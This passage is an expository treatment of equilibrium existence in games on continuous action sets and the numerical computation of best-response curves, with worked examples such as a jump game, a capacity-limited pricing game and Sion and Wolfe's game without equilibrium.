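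In the jump game, rounding to the grid 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1 moves an action by at most 0.005. The derivatives of u2 are at most 5.04 in x and 2.52 in y, in absolute value, so α = 0.0378 for player 2 and the regret is at most 0.0756. The sharper bound uses only the derivative in y and limits the regret to 0.0126. For player 1, whose payoff has a derivative in x of at most 0.345, the sharper bound is about 0.0017. An equilibrium of the 101-by-101 game is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium of the jump game with ε = 0.0126.

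To get an exact equilibrium, repeat the construction with α = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This produces pairs (pₙ, qₙ) with

U1(x, qₙ) ≤ U1(pₙ, qₙ) + 2/n for every x.

Any sequence of probability distributions on a closed bounded interval has a subsequence that converges to a distribution, in the sense that the average of every continuous function converges. So pₙ and qₙ converge to some p and q along a common subsequence. Because u1 is continuous, both sides of the inequality converge, so U1(x, q) ≤ U1(p, q). The same holds for player 2, so (p, q) is a mixed equilibrium. Owen uses a slight extension of Helly's second theorem, a classical result on the convergence of integrals, to take the limits in this type of argument.

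The payoffs in both running examples are polynomial and therefore continuous, so each game has a mixed equilibrium. Because the payoffs are polynomial, at least one such equilibrium in each game uses only a few actions, which makes the later calculation for the jump game possible.

### Continuous payoffs with a single peak: a pure equilibrium

A further condition on the shape of the payoffs guarantees a pure equilibrium. A player's payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own action if, for every level c, the actions that earn at least c form an interval. The payoff may rise, stay level and then fall, but it may not fall and then rise. Every concave payoff is quasi-concave. If each payoff is continuous in both actions and quasi-concave in the player's own action, the game has at least one pure equilibrium. *Remarks on Pseudo-continuity* (2022) attributes this theorem to Debreu, Glicksberg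 and Fan.

Here Kakutani's theorem applies directly to the square of actions, where φ(x, y) is the set of pairs (x′, y′) with x′ ∈ b1(y) and y′ ∈ b2(x). Quasi-concavity makes each set of best responses an interval, so φ has convex values even when players don't randomize. The other conditions hold for the same reasons as in a finite game.

If best responses are single-valued, the intermediate value theorem is enough. The first step is to show that b1 is continuous. Suppose yₙ → y, and let z be a limit of some subsequence of the best responses b1(yₙ). For every x,

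u1(b1(yₙ), yₙ) ≥ u1(x, yₙ).

Taking the limit along that subsequence gives u1(z, y) ≥ u1(x, y) for every x, so z is a best response to y. Since the best response is unique, z = b1(y). Every convergent subsequence of b1(yₙ) therefore has the limit b1(y), so b1(yₙ) → b1(y). The same argument shows that b2 is continuous, so the composite h(x) = b1(b2(x)) is also continuous.

Since h takes values in [0, 1], the difference h(x) - x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1. By the intermediate value theorem, it equals 0 at some x in [0, 1], and this x is a fixed point of h. As shown earlier, every fixed point of h belongs to a pure equilibrium.

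The theorem applies to the three-equilibrium game because each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own action. It also applies to the two-firm game in which the price cannot fall below zero. The payoffs in that game are not concave, but the theorem allows a payoff that rises, then falls to zero and stays there, as firm 1's payoff x·max(1 - x - y, 0) does. The jump game does not qualify because, at y = 0.5, player 1's payoff drops from 0 at x = 0.2 to -0.0081 at x = 0.5, then returns to 0 at x = 0.8.

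The condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Remarks on Pseudo-continuity* also gives a theorem by Morgan and Scalzo that replaces continuity with pseudo-continuity, a weaker property. For example, if a player with a continuous payoff receives a bonus whenever that payoff exceeds some threshold, the new payoff jumps but is still pseudo-continuous, because the player ranks the outcomes as before. Monotone best responses can also guarantee a pure equilibrium without continuity, as a later section explains.

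### Payoffs that jump

When a payoff is discontinuous, a player may have no best response. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, give an example with two shops on a street of length 1. Shop 1 chooses a location x in [0, 0.8] and shop 2 chooses a location y in [0.8, 1]. Customers are spread evenly along the street and go to the nearer shop. Shop 1 gets a fraction (x + y)/2 of the customers and shop 2 gets the rest, unless both locate at 0.8, in which case each gets half.

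Shop 2 does best at 0.8 whatever shop 1 does. Against y = 0.8, shop 1's share rises toward 0.8 as x approaches 0.8 from below, but drops to 0.5 at x = 0.8. Shop 1 therefore has no best response, and the game has no equilibrium, pure or mixed. It does have epsilon-equilibria for every ε > 0 if we measure regret against the share that shop 1 can approach but not reach. At x = 0.8 - 2ε, shop 1 gets 0.8 - ε.

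In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published conditions that rule out such cases. For two players with bounded payoffs on closed bounded intervals, a slightly simplified version guarantees a mixed equilibrium if:

- Each payoff is continuous except along finitely many curves, such as the diagonal x = y, and each curve is the graph of a continuous one-to-one function.
- The sum u1 + u2 is upper semicontinuous, which means that it never drops at a point below the limit of its values nearby.
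- For each of a player's actions there is a side, left or right, to which the player can move very slightly without losing anything in the limit, whatever the opponent does.

The shops fail the last condition. If both are at 0.8, shop 2 has a share of 0.5, and the slightest move to the right cuts that share to about 0.2.

Dasgupta and Maskin's proof takes limits of equilibria on finer and finer grids, as the proof for continuous payoffs does. Khan and colleagues explain that such a limit is an equilibrium if the players' equilibrium payoffs converge to their payoffs at the limit, and if the payoffs from deviating don't jump upward at the limit. Continuity guarantees both, so when payoffs are discontinuous, the conditions on the jumps have to guarantee them instead.

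### A pricing game with limited capacity

Two firms sell the same good to customers who together want one unit and will pay at most 1 for it. Each firm can supply up to 2/3 of a unit at no cost. Firm 1 charges x and firm 2 charges y, both in [0, 1]. The cheaper firm sells 2/3, and the other sells the remaining 1/3. If the prices are equal, each sells 1/2. So

u1(x, y) = 2x/3 if x < y, x/2 if x = y, and x/3 if x > y,

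and u2 has the same form with the roles reversed.

If firm 2 charges y ≤ 1/2, firm 1 does best to charge 1 and sell to the leftover customers, which earns 1/3, more than it would get by undercutting. If y > 1/2, firm 1 can earn almost 2y/3 by charging just under y. But it has no best price, because for any price below y, a slightly higher one still below y earns more, and at y itself its sales fall to 1/2. Firm 1's best-response curve is therefore b1(y) = 1 for y ≤ 1/2 and empty for y > 1/2. The game has no pure equilibrium, because both prices would have to be 1 and neither firm has a best response to 1.

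A mixed equilibrium exists because Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions hold. The payoffs jump only where x = y. As the two prices approach a common price r, the firms' total earnings approach r, which is also their total at the tie. A firm that slightly undercuts a tie loses nothing in the limit, since its sales rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

To find one, suppose both firms draw their prices from the same distribution, with no single price having positive probability. Let F(p) be the probability that a firm charges at most p, where p now stands for a price. A firm that charges p earns on average

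p·[(2/3)(1 - F(p)) + (1/3)F(p)] = p(2 - F(p))/3.

Every price in the mix has to earn the same amount, or the firm would drop the worse ones. If the highest price in the mix is 1, then F(1) = 1 and that amount is 1/3. Solving p(2 - F(p))/3 = 1/3 gives

F(p) = 2 - 1/p on [1/2, 1].

This function rises from 0 at p = 1/2 to 1 at p = 1, as a cumulative distribution should. A player who sets a price below 1/2 is certain to undercut the rival but earns 2p/3, which is less than 1/3. No deviation raises a player's profit, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. The average price is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

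### Better-reply security

In 1999 Philip Reny proposed a condition called better-reply security, which does not involve grids. A player can secure a payoff of c at a point (x, y) if the player has an action that earns at least c even when the opponent's action shifts slightly. A pair of payoffs is a limit pair at (x, y) if the players' payoffs approach it along some sequence of points converging to (x, y). The game is better-reply secure if, for every point that is not an equilibrium and every limit pair there, some player can secure strictly more than their payoff in that pair. When payoffs are bounded and the action intervals are closed and bounded, a better-reply secure game has a pure equilibrium if each player's payoff is quasi-concave in their own action. A mixed equilibrium exists if the game with mixed strategies is better-reply secure, because expected payoffs are always quasi-concave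 in a player's own distribution.

The proof is by contradiction. If there were no equilibrium, every pair of strategies would have a small region around it throughout which the same deviation benefits at least one player. Since the set of strategy pairs is compact, finitely many of these regions cover it, and one can blend their deviations into a single continuous map. By a fixed-point theorem, this map leaves some pair unchanged. At that pair, some player would strictly gain by making no change, which is impossible.

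The shop game is not secure in this sense. If shop 2 is at 0.8 and shop 1 approaches 0.8, the shares approach 0.8 and 0.2, and neither shop can secure more than its limiting share.

Two separate conditions are often easier to check. *Efficiency and Equilibria in Games of Optimal Derivative Design* (2011) quotes a version of Reny's theorem that requires a quasi-concave game to be payoff secure and reciprocally upper semicontinuous. Payoff security means that at every point each player can secure almost their current payoff. Reciprocal upper semicontinuity means that whenever one player's payoff drops at a limit point, another's rises. For symmetric games, *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) uses a version that requires payoff security only where all players choose the same strategy.

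Whether a pure equilibrium exists can depend on the tie-breaking rule alone. *Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 2. If Bob wins ties, both bidding 1 is an equilibrium. If Alice wins ties, there is no pure equilibrium, because at unequal bids the winner could bid less and still win, at equal bids below 2 Bob would bid slightly more, and at equal bids above 1 Alice would rather lose. Under either rule, Alice bidding 1 and Bob bidding 1 + ε is an epsilon-equilibrium, so the lack of an exact equilibrium makes little practical difference here.

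### A game with no mixed equilibrium

Some games on the square do not have even approximate equilibria. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a zero-sum example with payoffs

u1(x, y) = 1 if y < x or y > x + 1/2,

u1(x, y) = 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2,

u1(x, y) = -1 if x < y < x + 1/2.

The game models a contest over two battlefields. Each player divides one unit of force between them, with player 1 sending x to the first battlefield and player 2 sending y. Player 2 already has another half unit on the second. The larger force wins each battlefield. Player 1's payoff is the number of battlefields it wins minus the number it loses, plus 1.

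Whatever distribution player 1 uses, player 2 can keep player 1's average payoff to at most 1/3. If player 2 chooses y = 1, player 1 gets at most the probability that x < 1/2. If that probability exceeds 1/3, player 2 can choose a y slightly below 1/2, close enough that x < y has a probability of at least 1/3. Player 1 then loses 1 with a probability of at least 1/3 and gains at most 1 otherwise, so the average is at most 2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3.

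Player 1, however, can get an average payoff of at least 3/7 against any distribution of player 2's choices. Choosing x = 1 earns the probability that y < 1, which is at least 3/7 unless player 2 chooses y = 1 with probability above 4/7. In that case, x = 0 earns at least 3/7 unless y also lies strictly between 0 and 1/2 with probability above 1/7. If it does, player 1 can choose an x below 1/2 but close enough to it that, with probability at least 5/7, y is either 1 or strictly between 0 and x. Player 1 wins in both cases and loses with probability at most 2/7, so the average payoff is at least 5/7 - 2/7 = 3/7.

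At an equilibrium, player 1's payoff would have to be at most 1/3 and at least 3/7, so no equilibrium exists. The same reasoning shows that the two players' regrets always add up to at least 3/7 - 1/3 = 2/21. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/21.

Discretization fails here. Aspect and Ewerhart restrict both players to a grid of n equal steps. With at least four steps, the value of the finite game is 2/5 for even n and 3/7 for odd n, however fine the grid. For even n, player 1 chooses 0, the last grid point below 1/2, and 1, with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. As the grid gets finer, the middle action approaches 1/2. But when it reaches 1/2, player 2 can choose y = 1 and cut player 1's average payoff from 2/5 to 1/5. Continuity would have prevented this upward jump in player 2's payoff from deviating.

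The example also depends on its exact numbers. Aspect and Ewerhart show that the game does have an equilibrium if player 2's head start is any other number between 1/3 and 1. *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game* (Boudreau and Schwartz, 2019) keeps the head start and changes the payoffs only at (1, 0), where u1 becomes 0 instead of 1. It is then an equilibrium for both players to choose 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each, because when either player does this, player 1's average payoff is exactly 1/3 whatever the other player chooses.

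Boudreau and Schwartz explain the result by Monteiro and Page's uniform payoff security, which requires that a player can replace any action with one that does almost as well near every action of the opponent. Their altered game does not meet this condition. Player 2's action y = 1 earns 0 against both x = 1/2 and x = 1. Any replacement below 1 earns -1 against some x arbitrarily close to 1, and y = 1 earns -1 against x slightly below 1/2. The equilibrium is correct, but it has to be checked directly.

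Khan and colleagues instead widen the definition of a mixed strategy. They allow probabilities that add up correctly over finitely many separate sets but not necessarily over infinitely many. A shop can then locate "just under" 0.8, with probability 1 on every interval (0.8 - ε, 0.8) and probability 0 on every single point. With such strategies, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, but the game alone may no longer determine the payoffs. In Sion and Wolfe's game, player 1 gets 2/5 in one such equilibrium and 1/3 in another, depending on which player can get closer to 1/2. These equilibria are also hard to use as advice to players, because nobody can draw an action from such a strategy in the ordinary way.

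### A public procurement rule

A rule that Morocco introduced in 2023 for awarding public contracts leads to another discontinuous game. *The Moroccan Public Procurement Game* (Riane, 2025) studies it with two or more bidders, who care only about winning. The reference price is halfway between the authority's cost estimate E and the average bid, and the bidder closest to it from below wins. If every bid is above the reference price, the closest one wins, and a lottery settles ties.

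With two bidders, the reference price is (2E + x + y)/4. Given y, bidder 1 can match it exactly by bidding x = (2E + y)/3, which wins outright unless y = E. Against y = E, a bid slightly below E wins outright. So each bidder can win for certain against a known bid. The two chances of winning add up to 1, so at any pair of bids at least one bidder has a chance below 1 and can raise it to 1 by changing their bid. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium.

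Riane derives two mixed equilibria for this case. Bids here are measured so that the lowest admissible bid is 0 and E = 1. In one equilibrium, each bidder chooses between the intervals [0, 2/3) and [2/3, 8/9) with equal probability, then draws a bid uniformly from the chosen interval. Against this mixture, any bid below 8/9 wins with probability 1/2, and no higher bid does better. The other equilibrium uses the density 1/((1 - x)·ln 9) on [0, 8/9]. For more than two bidders, Riane proves that a symmetric mixed equilibrium exists but gives no formula.

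### Existence does not give a location

As Riane points out, existence results for discontinuous games do not provide a procedure for computing equilibrium strategies. The same is true of the general theorems for continuous games. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point but does not locate it, and Reny's proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that no equilibrium exists. In the proof for continuous payoffs, solving a finite game does give an approximate equilibrium with a known bound on regret, but the last step uses a convergent subsequence that the proof does not identify.

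The intermediate value theorem also guarantees only that an equilibrium exists. In the three-equilibrium game, h(0) = 0.028 and h(1) = 0.972, so h(x) - x changes sign between 0 and 1 and the curves must cross at least once. We can't tell from these two values where the curves cross or that they cross three times.

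## Computing a best-response curve

To draw player 1's best-response curve, we maximize u1(x, y) over x for each of a series of y values. In *Algorithms and Iterative Methods for Infinite Games*, Votroubek (2026) treats each maximization as a global optimization problem, because a payoff can have several local maxima and only a global maximum is a best response. The problem is usually manageable because x is a single variable on a bounded interval.

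### Maximizing over one action

A differentiable function on a closed interval reaches its maximum either at an endpoint or where its derivative is zero. So for each y:

1. Solve the first-order condition u1_x(x, y) = 0, where u1_x is the derivative of u1 in x, and keep every solution in [0, 1].
2. Compute the payoff at each solution and at both endpoints.
3. Keep every action that reaches the highest payoff, including ties.

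We repeat this for a grid of values of y, then add more values wherever neighbouring responses are far apart. If the payoff has kinks, they are also candidates.

In the jump game the derivative is

u1_x = -4(x - 0.2)(x - 0.5)(x - 0.8) + 0.05(0.5 - y).

At y = 0 it has three zeros, which makes five candidates:

| x | Payoff at y = 0 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.0256 | endpoint |
| 0.244 | 0.0055 | local maximum |
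| 0.426 | 0.0035 | local minimum |
| 0.830 | 0.0204 | global maximum |
| 1 | -0.0006 | endpoint |

The best response is 0.830. A local solver moves uphill in small steps until the slope is zero. If it starts at x = 0.2, where the slope is 0.025, it climbs to 0.244 and stops. The payoff there is about a quarter of the payoff at 0.830.

Such an error can produce a false equilibrium. Player 2's first-order condition in the jump game is y = 0.26 + x². Solving it together with player 1's gives three points, (0.215, 0.306), (0.502, 0.512) and (0.771, 0.855), but none of them is an equilibrium. At the second point, player 1's payoff is at a local minimum. At the other two, player 1 is at the lower of two payoff peaks and could gain by moving to the higher one, by about 0.006 at the first point and 0.011 at the third.

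These two points are local Nash equilibria, which *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) defines as points where no player gains from a small deviation. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) explains that without concave payoffs, every local equilibrium still satisfies the first-order conditions, but a point that satisfies them may not even be a local equilibrium.

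### Best responses at the endpoints

An endpoint can be a best response even if the derivative there is not zero. If x = 0 is best, then u1_x ≤ 0 there, because otherwise a slightly larger x would give a higher payoff. If x = 1 is best, then u1_x ≥ 0 there.

When the payoff is concave in x, these conditions are also sufficient, and one can simply cut the formula off at the endpoint. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, does this for two firms with production costs. If the price is 1 - x - y and each unit costs 0.4, firm 1's first-order condition gives (0.6 - y)/2, which is negative for y > 0.6. The best response is therefore

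b1(y) = max{0, (0.6 - y)/2}.

Cutting off a best response at the end of its interval can create equilibria. *Interval Methods for Computing Strong Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games* (Kubica and Woźniak, 2015) solves a game in which player 1 chooses x from [-1, 2.5] to minimize (x - y + 1)², and player 2 chooses y from [-1, 3] to minimize (y - x²)² + (x - 1)². The first-order conditions are x = y - 1 and y = x², with solutions near (-0.618, 0.382) and (1.618, 2.618). But y can't exceed 3, so player 2's best response is min{x², 3}. This creates a third equilibrium at (2, 3), which solving the two equations alone would miss.

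If player 1's payoff isn't concave in x, restricting the solution of the first-order condition to the interval can give the worst choice instead of the best. Suppose player 1 chooses x in [0, 1] and wants to be as far from player 2 as possible, with payoff (x - y)². The first-order condition gives x = y, which minimizes the payoff. The best response is 1 for y < 0.5, 0 for y > 0.5, and either endpoint for y = 0.5.

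### The slope of the curve

At an interior maximum, the first-order condition u1_x(b1(y), y) = 0 continues to hold as y changes slightly. Differentiating it in y gives

u1_xx·b1'(y) + u1_xy = 0,

where u1_xx is the second derivative of u1 in x. Hence

b1'(y) = -u1_xy/u1_xx,

with both derivatives taken at x = b1(y). The formula requires u1_xx < 0 and a unique best response. Since u1_xx is negative, the slope has the sign of the cross-partial, which is the basis of the monotonicity tests in the next section.

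In the three-equilibrium game, u1_xy = 12y(1 - y) and u1_xx = -2, so the slope is 6y(1 - y), which agrees with differentiating b1(y) = 3y² - 2y³ directly. In the jump game, u1_xy = -0.05 and

u1_xx = 0.36 - 12(x - 0.5)².

At y = 0, where x = 0.830, the second derivative is about -0.947 and the slope is about -0.053. The same formula gives a slope for the lower peak at x = 0.244, so a curve traced by slope alone can follow the wrong peak indefinitely.

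Where the best response is an endpoint of the interval, the curve's slope is usually zero. If x = 1 is the only best response to some y and u1_x is strictly positive there, x = 1 is also the best response to every nearby y. The curve has a kink where it reaches the endpoint. In the jump game, player 2's curve is 0.26 + x² until it reaches 1 at x = √0.74 ≈ 0.860 and then stays at 1, so its slope drops from about 1.72 to 0 at that point.

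A bound on the slope of the best-response curve limits how far the curve can move between grid points. Caruso and colleagues assume that actions are unbounded and that payoffs are strongly concave, meaning that the second derivative stays below some negative number. The best response then changes at most λ times as much as the opponent's action, where λ is the largest value of |u1_xy/u1_xx|. The same bound holds on bounded intervals, because cutting the curve off at the endpoints can't make it steeper. In the three-equilibrium game, λ = 1.5 for player 1. If we compute b1 at y = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, every other point of the curve lies within 0.0075 of the response at the nearest grid value.

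When u1_xx can reach zero there may be no such bound. Take

u1(x, y) = -(x - 0.5)⁴ + 0.5x(y - 0.5).

The best response b1(y) = 0.5 + ∛(y - 0.5)/2 is continuous, but its tangent is vertical at y = 0.5. Changing y from 0.5 to 0.501 moves the response by 0.05, so the curve could appear to jump there on a coarse grid.

### When the curve jumps

Claude Berge's maximum theorem separates steep curves from broken ones. Suppose u1 is continuous and the action interval does not depend on y. Then the highest attainable payoff,

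m(y) = max over x of u1(x, y),

is continuous in y, and the set of best responses is upper semicontinuous. On a closed bounded interval this amounts to the closed graph that Kakutani's theorem requires: as y approaches some y₀, the best responses to y can approach only best responses to y₀. The set may grow suddenly at y₀, but it can't suddenly lose the actions that nearby responses were approaching. Salas illustrates the difference with a set that equals {0} for t < 1 and [0, 1] at t = 1, which is upper semicontinuous, and one that equals [0, 1] for t < 1 and {0} at t = 1, which is not.

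If y₀ has only one best response, the best responses to nearby actions must approach it, so the curve is continuous at y₀. The previous section proved this for curves that are single-valued everywhere, but the best response only needs to be unique at y₀. If the curve jumps at y₀, the responses on the two sides approach different actions. Both actions must be best responses to y₀, so a jump requires a tie.

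A tie between best responses can either join two pieces of the curve or leave a gap between them. In the coordination game above, every x ties at y = 1/3, so the tied actions form a segment that joins the two pieces of player 1's curve. If player 1's payoff instead has two equally high peaks, only the two peak actions tie, and the curve has a gap between them.

### Player 1's curve in the jump game

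In the jump game, player 1's payoff has two local peaks for every y. As shown earlier, they tie at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8 when y = 0.5.

The two peaks are equally high only at y = 0.5. The derivative of u1 with respect to y is -0.05x, so increasing y lowers player 1's payoff more at the right-hand peak, where x is larger. The right-hand peak's advantage therefore shrinks steadily as y increases and is negative above y = 0.5.

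| y | b1(y) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.830 | 0.0204 |
| 0.25 | 0.816 | 0.0101 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.184 | -0.0024 |
| 1 | 0.170 | -0.0046 |

With x on the horizontal axis, the curve consists of two nearly vertical strands. The lower one runs from (0.830, 0) to (0.8, 0.5), and the upper one runs from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.170, 1). As y rises past 0.5, the best response jumps down by 0.6. The payoff m(y) is continuous at the jump, as Berge's theorem requires, but its slope changes there from -0.04 to -0.01. Amir and De Castro call a curve quasi-increasing if it never jumps down as the other player's action rises, so this curve is not quasi-increasing.

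Player 2's curve passes through the gap in player 1's curve, crossing y = 0.5 at x = √0.24, about 0.490. The right-hand strand of player 1's curve, where x is between 0.8 and 0.830, goes no higher than y = 0.5, while player 2's response there is at least 0.9. The left-hand strand goes no lower than y = 0.5, while player 2's response there is at most 0.3. The curves therefore never meet, so any equilibrium must be mixed.

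Plotting software can hide this jump because most programs join consecutive points with a line. Here the line would cross player 2's curve at about (0.490, 0.5), and the crossing would look like an equilibrium. It's safer to plot the computed points without joining them, and to refine the grid around any large step. As the spacing in y shrinks, the steps in x shrink too on a steep but continuous stretch, but they stay at about 0.6 at the jump.

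### A guaranteed maximum from a grid

If the first-order condition is hard to solve, one can evaluate the payoff on a grid of x values and take the best. To guarantee that this value is close to the true maximum, we need a Lipschitz bound L, which means that moving x by some distance changes the payoff by at most L times that distance. Any upper bound on |u1_x| can serve as L. In the jump game, L = 0.345.

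Let a and b be neighbouring grid points a distance d apart. For any x between them,

u1(x, y) ≤ u1(a, y) + L(x - a),

u1(x, y) ≤ u1(b, y) + L(b - x).

Averaging the two gives

u1(x, y) ≤ [u1(a, y) + u1(b, y) + L·d]/2.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives this bound for image verification. The true maximum therefore exceeds the best grid value by at most L·d/2.

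The bound can also exclude whole intervals. At y = 0 with d = 0.05, the highest of the 21 grid payoffs is 0.0202, at x = 0.85. No grid payoff up to x = 0.6 exceeds 0.0086, and L·d/2 is also about 0.0086, so the payoff on [0, 0.6] is at most about 0.0172. This is less than 0.0202, so the lower peak cannot be the best response. Applying the bound to the remaining intervals leaves only [0.65, 0.95], where the first-order condition has one solution, x = 0.830.

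The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm saves evaluations by always testing the point with the highest upper bound next. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, describe how the number of evaluations depends on the function. The algorithm uses few evaluations where the payoff is far below the maximum and many where it is close. The hardest function to certify is a constant one. Any action is optimal, but proving this to accuracy ε takes on the order of L/ε evaluations, since a narrow bump could lie between the tested points. *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (2026) constructs such a bump, with height ε and width 2ε/L. With L = 0.345 and ε = 0.001, it would be less than 0.006 wide, and a grid with spacing 0.01 could miss it.

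A bound on the second derivative does much better. Suppose |u1_xx| ≤ M, and let the grid include both endpoints. If the maximizer is an endpoint, the grid contains it. If it is interior, the slope there is zero and the nearest grid point is at most d/2 away, so by Taylor's theorem the loss is at most

M·(d/2)²/2 = M·d²/8.

In the jump game, M = 2.64. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.0001 takes 1,725 grid steps with the Lipschitz bound and 58 with the second-derivative bound.

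Payoffs are sometimes approximate, for instance when they come from a simulation. If each computed payoff is within α of the true one, the error bound grows by 2α, because the computed payoff may be up to α too high for the chosen action and up to α too low for the best one. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020) analyzes the adaptive search under the same kind of bounded error.

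### Small payoff errors, large action errors

These guarantees concern the payoff, but the curve consists of actions, and an action can be far from the best response while giving almost the same payoff. Near a smooth peak with second derivative -k, an action at distance δ from the peak lowers the payoff by about kδ²/2. A payoff error of ε therefore allows an action error of about √(2ε/k). In the jump game at y = 0, an ε of 0.0001 allows an error of about 0.015 in x. In the fourth-power example above, the same ε at y = 0.5 allows an error of 0.1.

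The problem is worse when two peaks are nearly tied. At y = 0.49, the right-hand peak in the jump game is only 0.0003 higher than the left-hand one, so a method accurate to 0.0003 might return 0.201 instead of 0.801. This would barely change player 1's payoff, but player 2 would respond with about 0.30 instead of 0.90. Small errors in player 1's payoff can therefore create or remove a crossing.

The remedy is to keep every grid point whose payoff is within M·d²/8 of the best grid value. Every true best response is then within d/2 of a point we keep, because the grid point nearest to it has a payoff within M·d²/8 of the true maximum. With d = 0.01 the threshold is 0.000033. At y = 0 we keep only 0.83, which proves that the best response lies in [0.825, 0.835]. At y = 0.5 we keep both 0.2 and 0.8, so the tie remains visible.

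### Formulas, grids and interval arithmetic

A formula is best when the first-order condition is easy to solve, as it is for player 2 in the jump game. It gives the whole curve, including its slope and the points where it reaches an endpoint. For a polynomial payoff of higher degree, a computer can find all the roots of the derivative for each y, and the comparison with the endpoints is the same. A grid suits payoffs that can be evaluated but not easily differentiated, if a bound on their rate of change is known.

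Root-finding and a grid both treat one y at a time. Interval arithmetic can prove statements about every y in a range by replacing numbers with intervals. Each operation returns an interval that contains every possible result, and the computer rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. Kubica and Woźniak use interval arithmetic to discard regions that cannot contain an equilibrium, and two of their tests apply directly to best responses.

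One test uses the sign of u1_x. For x in [0.9, 1] and y in [0, 0.1], the three factors of the derivative in the jump game lie in [0.7, 0.8], [0.4, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.2], so the derivative lies between -0.30 and -0.087. Player 1 therefore always gains by reducing x, and no action in [0.9, 1] is a best response to any y in [0, 0.1]. If the derivative were negative on an interval starting at x = 0, then 0 would have to stay on the list.

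The other test uses curvature. For x in [0.4, 0.6], u1_xx is at least 0.24 for every y, so u1 has no interior maximum in x there. The best-response curve therefore never takes values in this interval, which is the middle of the gap.

Interval arithmetic can give wider ranges than necessary because it treats repeated appearances of a variable as if they varied independently. For x in [0, 1], it evaluates x - x as [-1, 1]. If we multiply out the derivative above before evaluating it on the same ranges, the result is roughly [-1.44, 1.05], which doesn't determine the derivative's sign. Factoring the expression or splitting the ranges into smaller pieces usually narrows the result.

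General-purpose solvers often use branch and bound, which repeatedly splits the interval and discards pieces whose upper bound is below the best payoff found so far. The error is at most the remaining gap between the bounds. Votroubek compared several solvers on best-response problems. The local solver Ipopt matched the global solvers throughout on four examples, but did not do so on any of the standard optimization test functions. Gurobi, a commercial global solver, was fast enough to become the default choice. It does not return a certificate that others can check, so Votroubek compared its answers with those of a separate polynomial method where possible.

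## What monotone best responses tell you

Drawing a best-response curve can take many maximizations, but finding its direction often takes a single derivative. Once we know the direction of both curves, we can often tell whether a pure equilibrium exists, and sometimes that there is at most one, before solving for anything. We call a curve rising if it never goes down and falling if it never goes up, so a flat curve counts as both.

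### Testing the direction of a curve

The slope formula above shows that an interior best response moves in the direction given by the sign of the cross-partial. If that sign is the same on the whole square, the conclusion also covers endpoints and jumps. Suppose u1_xy ≥ 0 everywhere. Integrating it over the rectangle between x and x′ and between y and y′ gives

u1(x′, y′) - u1(x, y′) ≥ u1(x′, y) - u1(x, y) for x′ > x and y′ > y.

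Player 1's payoff has increasing differences if player 1 gains at least as much from raising x to x′ when player 2 plays the larger action as when player 2 plays the smaller one. *Existence and Structure of Nash Equilibria for Supermodular Games* (Yu, 2024) defines this property without derivatives, so it also applies to payoffs with kinks and jumps. When each player chooses a single number and both payoffs have increasing differences, the game is supermodular. Donald Topkis introduced these games in the late 1970s.

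Increasing differences is more than we need, because a best response depends only on which of two actions pays more, not on how much more. Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, work with a weaker condition called single crossing. For x′ > x and y′ > y it requires that

if u1(x′, y) ≥ u1(x, y), then u1(x′, y′) ≥ u1(x, y′),

and that the same holds with > in both places. As y rises, the gain from moving up to x′ can therefore change from negative to positive but never back. The condition is strict if ≥ on the left always implies > on the right.

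Under strict single crossing, player 1's best response never falls as y increases. Let a be a best response to y and b a best response to some y′ > y, and suppose b < a. Since a is a best response to y, u1(a, y) ≥ u1(b, y). Strict single crossing then gives u1(a, y′) > u1(b, y′), which contradicts b being a best response to y′, so b ≥ a.

Without strictness, the same steps give only u1(a, y′) ≥ u1(b, y′), so a is also a best response to y′. The largest best response to y′ is therefore at least a, and by a similar argument the smallest best response rises too. Other selections from tied best responses may not rise. The argument for a falling curve reverses all the inequalities between the two values of y.

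The payoff u1(x, y) = e^(-3y)·(xy - x²/2) satisfies single crossing but not increasing differences. Its cross-partial, e^(-3y)·(1 + 3x - 3y), is negative wherever y > x + 1/3, so increasing differences fails. But for any x′ > x, x′ gives player 1 at least as high a payoff as x exactly when y ≥ (x + x′)/2, so single crossing holds. The best response is b1(y) = y.

However, a sum of payoff terms that each satisfy single crossing may not satisfy it, as Quah and Strulovici point out in *Aggregating the single crossing property*. If player 1 in this example also pays a cost of 0.05x, the best response becomes y - 0.05e^(3y), or zero where that is negative. It rises to about 0.30 near y = 0.63 and falls back to zero by y = 1, even though the cost term satisfies single crossing on its own. You can check increasing differences one term at a time, which is a good reason to try it first.

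Even single crossing is not always needed. The proof compares a only with actions that a beats against y, and *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) mentions a weaker condition, the interval dominance order, under which best responses still rise. *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that considerably weaker conditions are enough for comparing the best responses to just two particular actions.

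### The cases

The composite map h(x) = b1(b2(x)) rises if both curves rise or both fall, and it falls if one curve rises and the other falls. When both curves rise, a larger x leads to a larger y, which leads to a larger response from player 1. When both fall, a larger x leads to a smaller y, which also leads to a larger response from player 1.

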